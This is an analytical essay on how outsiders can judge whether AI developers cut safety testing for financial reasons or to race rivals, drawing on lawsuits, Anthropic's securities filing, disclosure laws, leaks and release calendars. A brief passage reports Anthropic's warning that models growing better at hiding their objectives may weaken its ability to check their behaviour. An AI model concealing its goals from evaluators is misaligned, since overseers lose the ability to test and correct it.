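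Observers can reduce selection bias by setting the rule for choosing cases before looking at them, and preferably by including every case. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's public language, set four criteria in advance, including at least five years of public commitments on ethics or safety and a dated public archive. Only OpenAI met all four, so the study had no other company to compare it with. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) is a better model for claims about motive. It covers all 205 AI-related changes found in 48 companies' policies for people who report security flaws. An observer could likewise list every change to developers' safety frameworks before looking up each company's finances at the time of the change.

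Another error is to count copies of one report as several sources. On 2 December 2025 Fortune (2025) described Altman's code red memo and the delay to advertising, but its source was the news site The Information. Bloomberg Law had its own source for the memo but credited The Information for the delay. A reader of both articles therefore had two sources for the memo and only one for the delay. If the report of the delay favours racing by a ratio of 3, counting it four times would raise the ratio to 81. Readers can avoid this by tracing each claim to whoever first obtained it and asking how surprising the later articles are given the first. Even two reporters who read the memo separately would confirm only what Altman wrote, not why.

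The timing of a release can also mislead. A large developer has funding rounds, debt deals, staff share sales, ends of quarters and contract deadlines, and someone who looks hard enough will find one close to almost any release. If ten unrelated kinds of date each have a 10% chance of falling nearby, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. An observer should decide which kind of date to check, and how close it must be to count, before looking, or at least report how many dates failed to match.

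The last error is to read every outcome as confirmation. Suppose someone says OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November to please investors, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September to protect its reputation with them. Either explanation could be true. But if releasing a model and holding one back both count as evidence of financial pressure, neither decision is evidence of it. Under Bayes' rule, if finding a piece of evidence would raise confidence in a hypothesis, not finding it must lower that confidence. In Bennett's smoking-gun example, confidence rises from 0.40 to 0.73 if the evidence is found and falls to 0.36 if it isn't.

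The remedy is to write down beforehand what would count against the claim. An observer might write, "If Larkspur raises $10 billion and still cuts its tests just as much when Tansy is launching models, I will think financial pressure less likely." Outsiders often start asking about motive only after a release, but they can still write this down before they read the next filing or see the next launch. Fairfield and Charman advise observers who later think of a new explanation to add it and redo the whole calculation.

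### Whether to believe a company's stated reason

Companies usually explain their own decisions, and they know more about them than anyone else. Their explanations can also be specific enough to check. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, ten days after the code red memo. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief of applications, said the model was not a direct result of the code red. Her statement is believable, because ten days is too short a time to build a frontier model. But OpenAI could have brought the launch forward in that time, and her statement as reported doesn't rule that out. Less than a week after the launch, Fortune (2025) described GPT-5.2 as the first part of OpenAI's counterattack against Google.

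A company might give the same reason for a decision whatever its real motive. Fairfield and Charman therefore treat the fact that a source made a statement, rather than its content, as the evidence. The observer then asks how likely the source was to make that statement under each motive. Two days before the GPT-5.2 launch, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, explained the push as an effort to improve the models faster in chosen areas, according to Fortune (2025). A company would probably say the same if it were racing competitors, short of money or simply improving its product, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Lightcap's explanation may well be true, but it gives outsiders almost no reason to revise their view of OpenAI's motive.

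An admission of racing deserves more weight, though perhaps less than it seems to. Altman has said, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." An executive whose company was only waiting for its product to be ready would be less likely to say that. But an executive who needed money might say it, because investors like to hear that a company intends to win, and few executives want to announce that they need cash. Stated reasons will therefore tend to make racing look more common than financial pressure.

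A company's statements are more credible when it gives up or risks something to make them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes asking how hard it would be to send a signal "successfully" without doing what it implies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes several ways a company can send a more credible signal. It can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, pay for testing facilities up front, or accept inspections that will cost it money for years. By comparison, a company gives up very little when it issues a press release about caring for safety.

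The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected technology partners, because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a broad release. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public by holding back its most capable model, which makes the safety reason easier to believe. But the decision also advertised how powerful the model was, which could have helped Anthropic with customers and investors. The stated reason deserves less weight the more likely it is that Anthropic would have held the model back for the publicity alone.

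## Court records, securities filings and mandated disclosures

Companies choose what to put in a press release, but they have much less choice in court, in a share offering or under recent AI safety laws. Lying in any of these settings can lead to fines or lawsuits, and lying in court or to investors can also lead to prison. These penalties make compelled statements more reliable than voluntary ones, but not complete, because none of the rules is designed to reveal why a company made a particular safety decision.

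### Evidence from lawsuits

In a US civil case, each side can demand the other's documents before trial, a process called discovery. It covers emails, chat messages, board papers and private notes, provided they are relevant to a legal claim or defence and the cost of finding them is proportionate. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath in a deposition and may use the transcript or video at trial. A witness who knowingly lies about something important commits perjury, which carries up to five years in federal prison. If a company deliberately destroys messages, the judge can tell the jury to assume they were damaging.

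Outsiders never see most of this material. Requests for legal advice are generally exempt from discovery, and judges usually let companies keep business documents confidential. The public mostly sees what lawyers attach to a motion or show at trial, and each side picks what helps it win. If the parties settle early, the public may see nothing.

The largest release of OpenAI's internal papers came from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded the organisation as a non-profit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He later founded a rival developer, xAI, and sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission in pursuit of profit. The trial ran from April to May 2026. Musk's lawyers used Greg Brockman's journal, in which he asked how to reach $1 billion, to suggest that the change was motivated by personal gain. OpenAI had already answered that Musk's side quoted the journal out of context. It also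 argued that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company under his control and was suing to hurt a competitor.

An email Musk sent to OpenAI's leaders in December 2018 is better evidence of the company's need for money than the journal. He told them that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed billions a year immediately. He saw no chance of OpenAI mattering next to Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind without a dramatic change in resources and execution. A few months later, OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The email suggests that a need for cash helped shape OpenAI's structure, and that the need came from trying to keep up with Google. But the email is about funding, so it is not direct evidence that financial pressure affected safety decisions such as how long to test a model.

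Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave a deposition, as did Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive for a few days in November 2023. Their testimony dealt largely with whether Altman had been honest with his colleagues and the board. His honesty matters for safety whatever his motives, because directors can't oversee safety checks if they are misinformed about them. But the testimony is weak evidence about motive, because a chief executive might mislead a board to raise money, to launch before Google or just to avoid an argument.

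Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on preparing for advanced AI, testified that the company's commitment to safety had eroded. An employee can describe such a change accurately without knowing what caused it. OpenAI might have paid less attention to safety because it was short of cash, because it was racing Google, or because its managers thought the products were safe enough. Cross-examination can reveal how much a witness saw first-hand, but lawyers ask only questions that help their own client. Neither side needed to establish what OpenAI would have done with more money, and the judge had told both sides that AI's safety risks were not on trial.

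OpenAI won because Musk sued after the legal deadline. The verdict did not settle whether greed, a need for funds or something else drove the company's change of structure, so it does not clear OpenAI's motives.

Product-liability suits can address safety decisions more directly, because the plaintiffs have to examine how a company designed and tested its product. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model to one week to launch ahead of Google. They also allege that the launch helped raise OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

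These claims come from a complaint, which sets out what the plaintiffs hope to prove. Even if the claims are all true, they suggest a race with Google more than financial pressure, because Google's launch would explain the hurry and the valuation rose afterwards. An internal test schedule, with messages about why it changed, would be much more informative, and the parents' lawyers can use the suit to demand one.

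### What a company must tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must describe its business, finances, important contracts and main risks in a filing called an S-1. If the filing contains a false statement that matters to investors, or misleads them by leaving out a fact, buyers of the shares can sue. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they checked the filing carefully. A deliberate falsehood is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

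The company still writes its own prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, though staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) do read drafts and ask for changes. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* compared Anthropic's drafts with the public versions and found that a table of contractual obligations stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the public filing of 26 October. Until Anthropic filled it in on 2 November, anyone estimating the financial pressure from its compute commitments had to piece the figures together from other sources.

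Comparing drafts can also show where a company softened or strengthened a statement about safety. The National Law Review analysis cautions that not every change comes from the SEC, because the business may have changed or managers may have reconsidered. The SEC normally publishes its staff's letters and the company's replies some weeks after an offering, so outsiders can check which statements the staff questioned.

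The risk factors have attracted the most attention. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, they fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI. SpaceX's 38 pages also cover rockets and satellites. The difference in length doesn't show that Anthropic is under more financial pressure or that xAI's models are safer. Anthropic often talks about catastrophic risk in public, so its lawyers could hardly leave the subject out of the filing.

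SpaceX's filing is an official source on xAI's finances. However, a large loss at xAI is weaker evidence of a cash shortage than the same loss at an independent company, because a developer in a larger group can spend money earned or raised by the rest of the group.

Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves. If a model causes a disaster and the share price falls, investors may sue, and the company can answer that it warned them. US courts often dismiss complaints about optimistic forecasts when the forecasts came with specific warnings. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) observes that the filing covers harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. Anthropic also warns in the filing that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation."

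A warning that safety and revenue could conflict would probably appear in a securities filing whether or not money had ever affected a safety decision, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A change in tense would be better evidence. US courts have let investors sue companies that described a problem as something that might happen when it already had. If a developer wrote one year that it "may" shorten its safety tests for commercial reasons, and the next year that it "has" done so, it would be close to admitting that money had affected a safety decision.

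### What Anthropic disclosed about pace and safety

Anthropic gave investors both a financial and a competitive reason for releasing models often. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, describe a draft filing in which the company said that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. The company also called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development." An outsider can't tell from these statements which reason the company would put first if the two conflicted.

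In the same draft, Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive" and said that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. It didn't disclose how much it spent on safety. Wang and Soni add that Anthropic had separately reported that safety took up about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. If Anthropic published this figure every quarter, readers could see whether safety's share falls when money is tight, which they can't tell from a single week.

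Anthropic's warning about its fixed costs is the clearest description of possible financial pressure. Customers mostly pay Anthropic for what they use, but it must pay many of its infrastructure costs regardless of usage. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that slower growth could strain the company's cash and make it more likely to default on its financing. Larkspur faced the same problem in the earlier example when its revenue grew by 25% a year instead of doubling. The warning is good evidence that this kind of pressure could arise, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would cut. The danger was not immediate, since Anthropic held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in September.

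Other passages suggest pressure to race competitors. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, and that some rivals for computing power have "significantly greater financial resources", according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO: 9 things investors must examine before betting on Claude maker* (2026). thezvi reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI systems build their own successors, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't do this. A company that believed this would have a reason to hurry even with plenty of cash, though losing to rivals would eventually hurt its revenue.

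thezvi also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. It has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but wants any further measures to apply to the whole industry. This is unusually useful because it implies a counterfactual: Anthropic would go more slowly if its rivals did. That is what racing predicts. The evidence is still limited, because a company can call for a joint slowdown at little cost while it thinks one unlikely, and a joint slowdown would also protect its sales.

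Anthropic also disclosed non-financial reasons why its safety tests could fail. Boston 25 News reports that the company warned new models could arrive too quickly to evaluate, partly because models play a growing role in its own research. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that as models get better at hiding their objectives, the company's ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline". NDTV Profit adds that Anthropic regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that it will judge correctly.

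If Anthropic released a dangerous model, it could plausibly have made an honest mistake rather than ignored a known problem for money. Its choice to keep building such models could still reflect commercial motives. David Hsu, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous systems even though it admits that safety may not keep up.

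### Who could make Anthropic put money first

Claims about investor pressure depend on whether investors can make the company do anything. At Anthropic, ordinary shareholders have little formal power. The seven co-founders control a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares, so their leverage comes from contracts and funding.

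The Trust is weaker than its board majority suggests. thezvi notes that the founders and employees can together overrule it, and describes it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The founders also have money at stake. They sold more than 23 million shares in the IPO, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 each, those shares come to about $1.9 billion.

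According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the founders' control would end after a 450-day transition, which begins if, for 90 consecutive days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the special share. That share and the employees' special shares would then disappear. The Trust would have more power, and so would ordinary shareholders on the matters they vote on.

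Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors can therefore delay a model for safety reasons without breaching a duty to maximise profit. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so members of the public can't use it to sue a company for putting revenue first.

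This structure makes it less plausible that shareholders could force Anthropic to rush a release, but it doesn't rule out financial pressure. The founders may still want a high share price to raise more money, keep staff who own shares, or increase their own wealth.

### Better evidence in investor documents

Contracts are usually better evidence than risk factors because they show what a company stood to gain or lose on a particular date. Companies must file important contracts with the SEC, although they can black out some confidential terms. An observer could look for payments tied to a launch date, loans that require a minimum level of revenue, or executive bonuses tied to sales. Such terms would show an incentive, but not that the company changed its tests because of it.

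Listed companies also have to publish results every quarter and report certain major events within four business days. Anthropic's IPO will therefore let outsiders compare its safety decisions with regular financial figures, which they couldn't do while it was private.

OpenAI has not published an S-1, but in March 2026 the press reported on a document in which it described its risks to investors. A private company can raise money from selected investors without filing such a document publicly. Fraud law still applies, but an investor who sues under it generally has to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, which makes the case harder to win than one over a faulty S-1. OpenAI had much the same reason as Anthropic to list every danger, so its warnings are no better evidence of motive than Anthropic's. They are also harder to check, because outsiders depend on the passages that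 reporters chose to publish.

### Laws that require safety disclosure

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The table gives the main rules for the largest developers.

| Law | What becomes public | What stays confidential | Maximum fine |
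|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments | Incident reports and assessments of risks from internal use, which go to the state, and redacted trade secrets or security details | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The safety framework and similar reports on new models | Incident reports to the state and redacted details | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
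| EU AI Act | A summary of the data used to train the model | Technical documents and serious-incident reports, which go to regulators | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to give regulators a safety framework and a detailed report on each of their riskiest models. They have to publish only summaries, and only where doing so helps reduce serious risks. Regulators may therefore have much better evidence about shortened safety tests than outsiders do.

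SB 53 comes closest to requiring developers to disclose their motives. A large developer that makes an important change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. An observer can compare the dated versions to see what changed, then look up the company's finances at the time.

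None of the three laws requires a developer to disclose a financial reason for a safety decision. Suppose Larkspur cuts its planned testing from twelve weeks to four just before a funding round and changes its framework to allow this. It could justify the change by saying that its new automated tests are faster. If that is true, Larkspur doesn't have to add that it also needed the money.

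## Leaked documents and anonymous sources

Leaks can reveal a company's finances months before it files them, and internal arguments it may never have to disclose. Anthropic gave no financial figures when it announced its draft S-1, so until the public filing, much of what outsiders knew about its finances came from leaked drafts and unnamed sources.

### Four grades of leak

A document published in full is the strongest kind of leak, because readers can check its date, its author and the passages around any quotation. It may still be a draft that managers rejected, or the only alarming memo out of twenty. Departing staff may release it to warn the public or to retaliate against the company, and rivals gain if it makes the company look careless.

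More often, a reporter sees the document but publishes only parts of it. Readers then have to trust the reporter to copy accurately and choose fairly. *Exclusive-Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (Wang, 2026) described a draft of Anthropic's prospectus this way for Reuters on 28 September. Executives, lawyers and bankers handle an IPO draft, and they don't all want the same headlines. Existing investors gain when the public hears that revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, while investors who hope to buy cheaply gain when it hears about a $42 billion loss. Both facts were in the September draft, so readers can't tell from its contents who leaked it.

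A source may instead describe a document or figure that the reporter hasn't seen. The reporter then can't tell whether the source left out a condition or confused run rate with revenue. Sometimes the source is the company. A favorable figure can raise the price investors pay in a funding round, and if the figure turns out to be wrong, the company suffers little harm because it was leaked anonymously.

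Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, accused Anthropic of planting stories that it was profitable while refusing to say so in writing. A month later, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, the company reported in a filing an operating profit of $974 million for April to June and an operating loss of $567 million for July to September. Gruber wrote on the last day of the loss-making quarter, so he was right to doubt that Anthropic was profitable at the time, although he was wrong that it would never claim a profit in a filing. The figures don't show whether Anthropic planted the earlier stories.

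A source's own belief is the weakest grade of evidence. Suppose a tester at Larkspur tells a reporter, "We got four weeks instead of twelve because the board wanted the model out before the funding round." The tester knows about the four weeks first-hand, but the reason is a guess, though perhaps a well-informed one, unless the tester was at the board meeting or read its minutes. If the reporter then writes that Larkspur cut its tests to please investors, "according to a person familiar with the matter", readers can't tell which part the tester knew and which part was a guess.

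### Testing the Anthropic leaks

Outsiders can now check several leaks against Anthropic's filings. The filed figures below come from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, The Tech Portal, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

| | Reported before the filing | Filed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | $4.59 billion |
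| Net loss, 2025 | $42 billion | $41.9 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter of 2026 | 11% | About 15% |

The 2025 figures that Reuters took from the draft match almost exactly, which is good evidence that the draft was genuine and that Reuters copied it correctly. But this was an easy test for a leak, because Anthropic had already prepared the numbers for publication.

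The third-quarter figures came from Bloomberg, according to thezvi. The revenue figure was within 1% of the filed one, but the margin was four percentage points too low. Companies choose which costs to leave out of an "adjusted" margin, so Bloomberg's figure may have used a different adjustment or preliminary results.

Another leak can be checked less directly. On 17 August Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's run rate was over $65 billion at the end of July. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion when multiplied by four, so the source was probably right. But the two figures cover different periods. According to National Law Review, Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscription fees. The leaked figure therefore mostly reflected July sales, while the quarter also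 included August and September.

If the run rate was $65 billion in July and sales then stayed flat, revenue for the quarter would have been about $16.3 billion. Actual revenue was only 4% higher, so if the source was right, Anthropic's growth slowed sharply after July. Anthropic's compute commitments assume rapid growth, so a reader who saw the leak in August and expected the earlier growth to continue would have underestimated the pressure on the company.

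### How a correct figure led to a wrong claim

Coverage of the September draft also included a much larger mistake. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* carried a version of the Reuters story in which Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on computing and infrastructure "in coming year" and had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments. If both figures were right, Anthropic would run out of money in about two weeks without new income, and financial pressure could explain almost anything it did.

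Another copy of the Reuters story gives the period as "in coming years". A second Reuters story the next day, published by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, gave it as a decade. It listed deals that add up to $518 billion: $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $31.4 billion with Microsoft, $161.2 billion for equipment from Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion with xAI and about $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD. The first four deals make up 80% of the total, which matches Anthropic's statement that about 80% of the spending is either non-cancellable or owed whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic could cancel most of the xAI deal with 90 days' notice.

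Accounts of the amended 2 November filing confirm that "in coming year" was wrong. National Law Review gives total commitments of $895.4 billion, and The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due within 12 months. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, so it could pay a year of these bills without earning anything. The "in coming year" wording overstated the annual bill more than sevenfold, even though total commitments had grown since the September draft.

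The leaked cash figure of $20 billion was accurate as of 31 December 2025, but Anthropic then raised much more money and held $131.7 billion by the end of June 2026. On 20 October, Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026) still compared the $20 billion with the $518 billion in commitments. It correctly called the commitments long-term, but comparing an old cash balance with bills that run into the 2030s made Anthropic look nearly bankrupt.

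Even reporters who worked from the public filing of 26 October reached different totals, because Anthropic had not yet filled in its own. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* reported a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, which included contracts that Anthropic could cancel. Fortune added $417 billion of agreements to $125 billion to $150 billion of reserved capacity and got $542 billion to $567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. The official total of $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals without fixed amounts. Comparing the September figure with the November one would therefore mix up new commitments with changes in what people counted.

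The commitments put Anthropic under pressure to grow. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, published by Tom's Hardware, estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

The terms of one financing deal are better evidence of this pressure than the totals. Anthropic can cover some lease payments by issuing convertible notes to Broadcom at 9% interest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. If Anthropic misses the deal's revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may be able to convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount. Anthropic therefore has a specific financial reason to meet a revenue target, but no public evidence links that target to a safety decision.

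### OpenAI's unconfirmed figures

OpenAI has no public S-1, so outsiders can't check leaks about its revenue in the same way. On 13 August 2026 The Business Times reported that OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion. On 29 September Axios put the company's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. Both figures came from unnamed sources. If both used the same measure and were current when published, OpenAI's revenue grew by about three quarters in less than seven weeks. But the August figure may describe an earlier month, and "annual recurring revenue" has no standard definition.

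On the day of the Axios report, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI and its existing shareholders would gain if those investors believed the higher revenue figure. That is a good reason to want a second source, but it doesn't show that the figure was false, since a true figure would have helped OpenAI just as much.

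SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* recounts a later Bloomberg report that OpenAI secured about $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 11% below the valuation first reported, and might raise up to $20 billion in the round. The first report could still have been accurate, because a company can ask for one price and accept another. Publicizing a high asking price may also help the company bargain. OpenAI might have accepted less because it needed the money, or because investors had become warier of AI companies in general.

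SmartAsset notes that OpenAI must publish its S-1 at least 15 days before it starts presenting an offering to investors. If the $70 billion figure was right and sales didn't fall afterwards, the filing should show revenue of about $17.5 billion or more for the last quarter of 2026. Until the filing is public, anyone who argues that OpenAI was under financial pressure when it released GPT-6.2 Astra should check whether the argument holds with either revenue figure.

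### Why leaks about motives are harder to check

Public companies eventually have to report their revenue, losses and cash, but they don't have to explain why they shortened a safety test. The people who made that decision may have discussed it without writing anything down, and they may have had different reasons or remember it differently. A leaked memo, such as the December 2025 "code red" memo, is better evidence than a later recollection because it records what an executive told staff at the time, though that may not be the real reason.

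News about Anthropic's IPO shows that a reported date is easier to check than a reported motive. Reuters cited sources who said the company would probably list after the US midterm elections in November. They were right, as Anthropic began trading on 19 November. Kiplinger's *Anthropic to Seek $2 Trillion IPO Valuation* added that Anthropic and OpenAI had both delayed their offerings "amid the rising dialogue about AI safety." The listing date doesn't show whether safety affected Anthropic's timing.

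A news story can also state a motive without giving a source. The Korea Times' copy of the Reuters article says Anthropic released Opus 5.5 "to counter OpenAI's momentum" ahead of its own IPO. The other copy mentions the release but gives no reason. The Korea Times doesn't attribute the motive to the prospectus, to Anthropic or to an unnamed source, so it may be the journalists' interpretation. A reader could easily mistake it for something in the leaked document and cite it as evidence of racing.

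Accurate figures can also make a doubtful claim about motive more believable. Suppose a source tells a reporter Larkspur's quarterly revenue and adds that investors forced an early launch. When Larkspur later files the same revenue figure, readers may decide that the source was right about the investors too. But someone in the finance department can know the exact revenue without knowing why the safety team got only four weeks.

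Outsiders may collect dozens of confirmed facts about a company's finances and almost none about its test results or how its managers viewed rivals. Financial pressure will then look like the best-supported motive simply because it left the most records.

### Tracing a story to its first source

A reader can check most leaked figures with the following steps, which would have caught the error about the $518 billion.

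1. Follow the credits back to the earliest article. If it is behind a paywall, search for its headline, because other outlets often republish agency stories in full. The website of 93.3 The Drive, a radio station, carries Wang's article with her byline and the original date.

2. Work out what the first reporter had: the full document, a look at it, a source's description of it or a source's opinion.

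3. Compare the wording of different copies. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* repeated "in the coming year" and said that the prospectus "is out", a month before the public could read it. Conditions can also disappear. The Wall Street Journal wrote of a later draft that Anthropic couldn't cancel "the bulk" of about $450 billion in cloud deals, as thezvi quotes it. In Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, all $450 billion had become impossible to cancel.

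4. Look for later stories by the same reporter or outlet, and check the date of every figure. SmartAsset's page describes OpenAI's $1.4 trillion target as scaled back in one paragraph and as current in another, probably because someone updated only part of it.

5. Test whether the figure is plausible. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, so $518 billion in one year would have been a seventyfold increase.

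6. When an official figure appears, compare it with the leak only if both cover the same period and count the same things.

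## Release dates, funding rounds and rival launches

Suppose Larkspur releases a notable model every eight weeks. Then 28 of every 56 days fall within 14 days of a release. If an observer counts any funding round in that window as a match, half of all rounds will match on average, even if Larkspur's managers ignore funding when they schedule releases. With three funding rounds, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If Larkspur releases a model every four weeks, every funding round falls within 14 days of a release, so a match is certain.

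These figures assume evenly spaced releases. Bunched releases leave longer gaps, which makes a match less likely, but a longer list of releases makes a match more likely. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* counts 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic over eight years, or about one a month for each company. With that many releases, most funding rounds will have one nearby.

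### How to test a match

A sound test starts with releases chosen by a rule unrelated to money. One such rule, from *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), is to record the dates when a developer beat its own previous best score on a benchmark. The observer also has to decide which date to use for each release. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which covers 47 models, uses the announcement date on the developer's website where there is one. Funding rounds need a similar rule, because a company may agree a round, announce it and receive the money in three different months.

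The next choice is the window. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussion of new models, bases each company's window on the shortest gaps between its releases, 46 days for OpenAI and 55 for Anthropic. This keeps the reactions to two releases apart, but a funding test with such wide windows would match nearly everything. Windows chosen after looking at the dates are worse. Taboga (2026) admits in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the boundaries of the study's windows are "somewhat arbitrary". DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, so a narrow window around the release would have missed the reaction.

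The observer then counts the matches and compares the total with the number expected by chance. One way to estimate that number is to move all the financial dates forward by the same random number of days, return any that pass the end of the period to its start, and count the matches again, repeating this several thousand times. This keeps the gaps between the financial dates but breaks any link with the releases. If the real calendar has more matches than 95% of the shuffled ones, coincidence is a poor explanation. Even then, the releases could be influencing the financial dates, since a company may time its fundraising to follow a good launch.

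No published study appears to test AI developers' release dates against their own funding in this way. GovAI comes closest. It examined 68 cases in which a model reached the EU or UK late or not at all, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or an unready product. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares 29 frontier releases with the share returns of listed companies. Its list of release dates would be a good starting point for a funding study.

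### Releases and funding in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the two companies' main releases, funding rounds and steps toward a stock market listing. It leaves out cheaper models and several updates to Anthropic's Opus line between February and September 2026.

| Period | Anthropic releases | Anthropic funding and listing | OpenAI releases | OpenAI funding and listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb | $3.5bn round, 3 Mar | GPT-4.5, 27 Feb | $40bn round, 31 Mar |
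| Apr–Jun 2025 | Opus 4, 22 May | | o3, 16 Apr | |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | Opus 4.1, 5 Aug; Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep | $13bn round, 2 Sep | GPT-5, 7 Aug | |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | Opus 4.5, 24 Nov | Microsoft and Nvidia investment, 19 Nov | GPT-5.1, 12 Nov; GPT-5.2, 11 Dec | Staff share sale, 2 Oct |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | Opus 4.6, 5 Feb | $30bn round, 12 Feb | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 Feb; GPT-5.4, 5 Mar | $110bn announced, 27 Feb; $122bn total, 31 Mar |
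| Apr–Jun 2026 | Fable 5, 9 Jun | $965bn valuation, May; draft S-1, 1 Jun | GPT-5.5, 23 Apr; GPT-5.6 preview, 26 Jun | Draft S-1, June |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | Fable 5.1, 1 Sep; Opus 5.5, 22 Sep | | GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep | |
| Oct–Nov 2026 | Fable 5.2, 9 Nov | Public S-1, 26 Oct; investor tour, 10 Nov; first trade, 19 Nov | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov | First $11bn received by 6 Nov |

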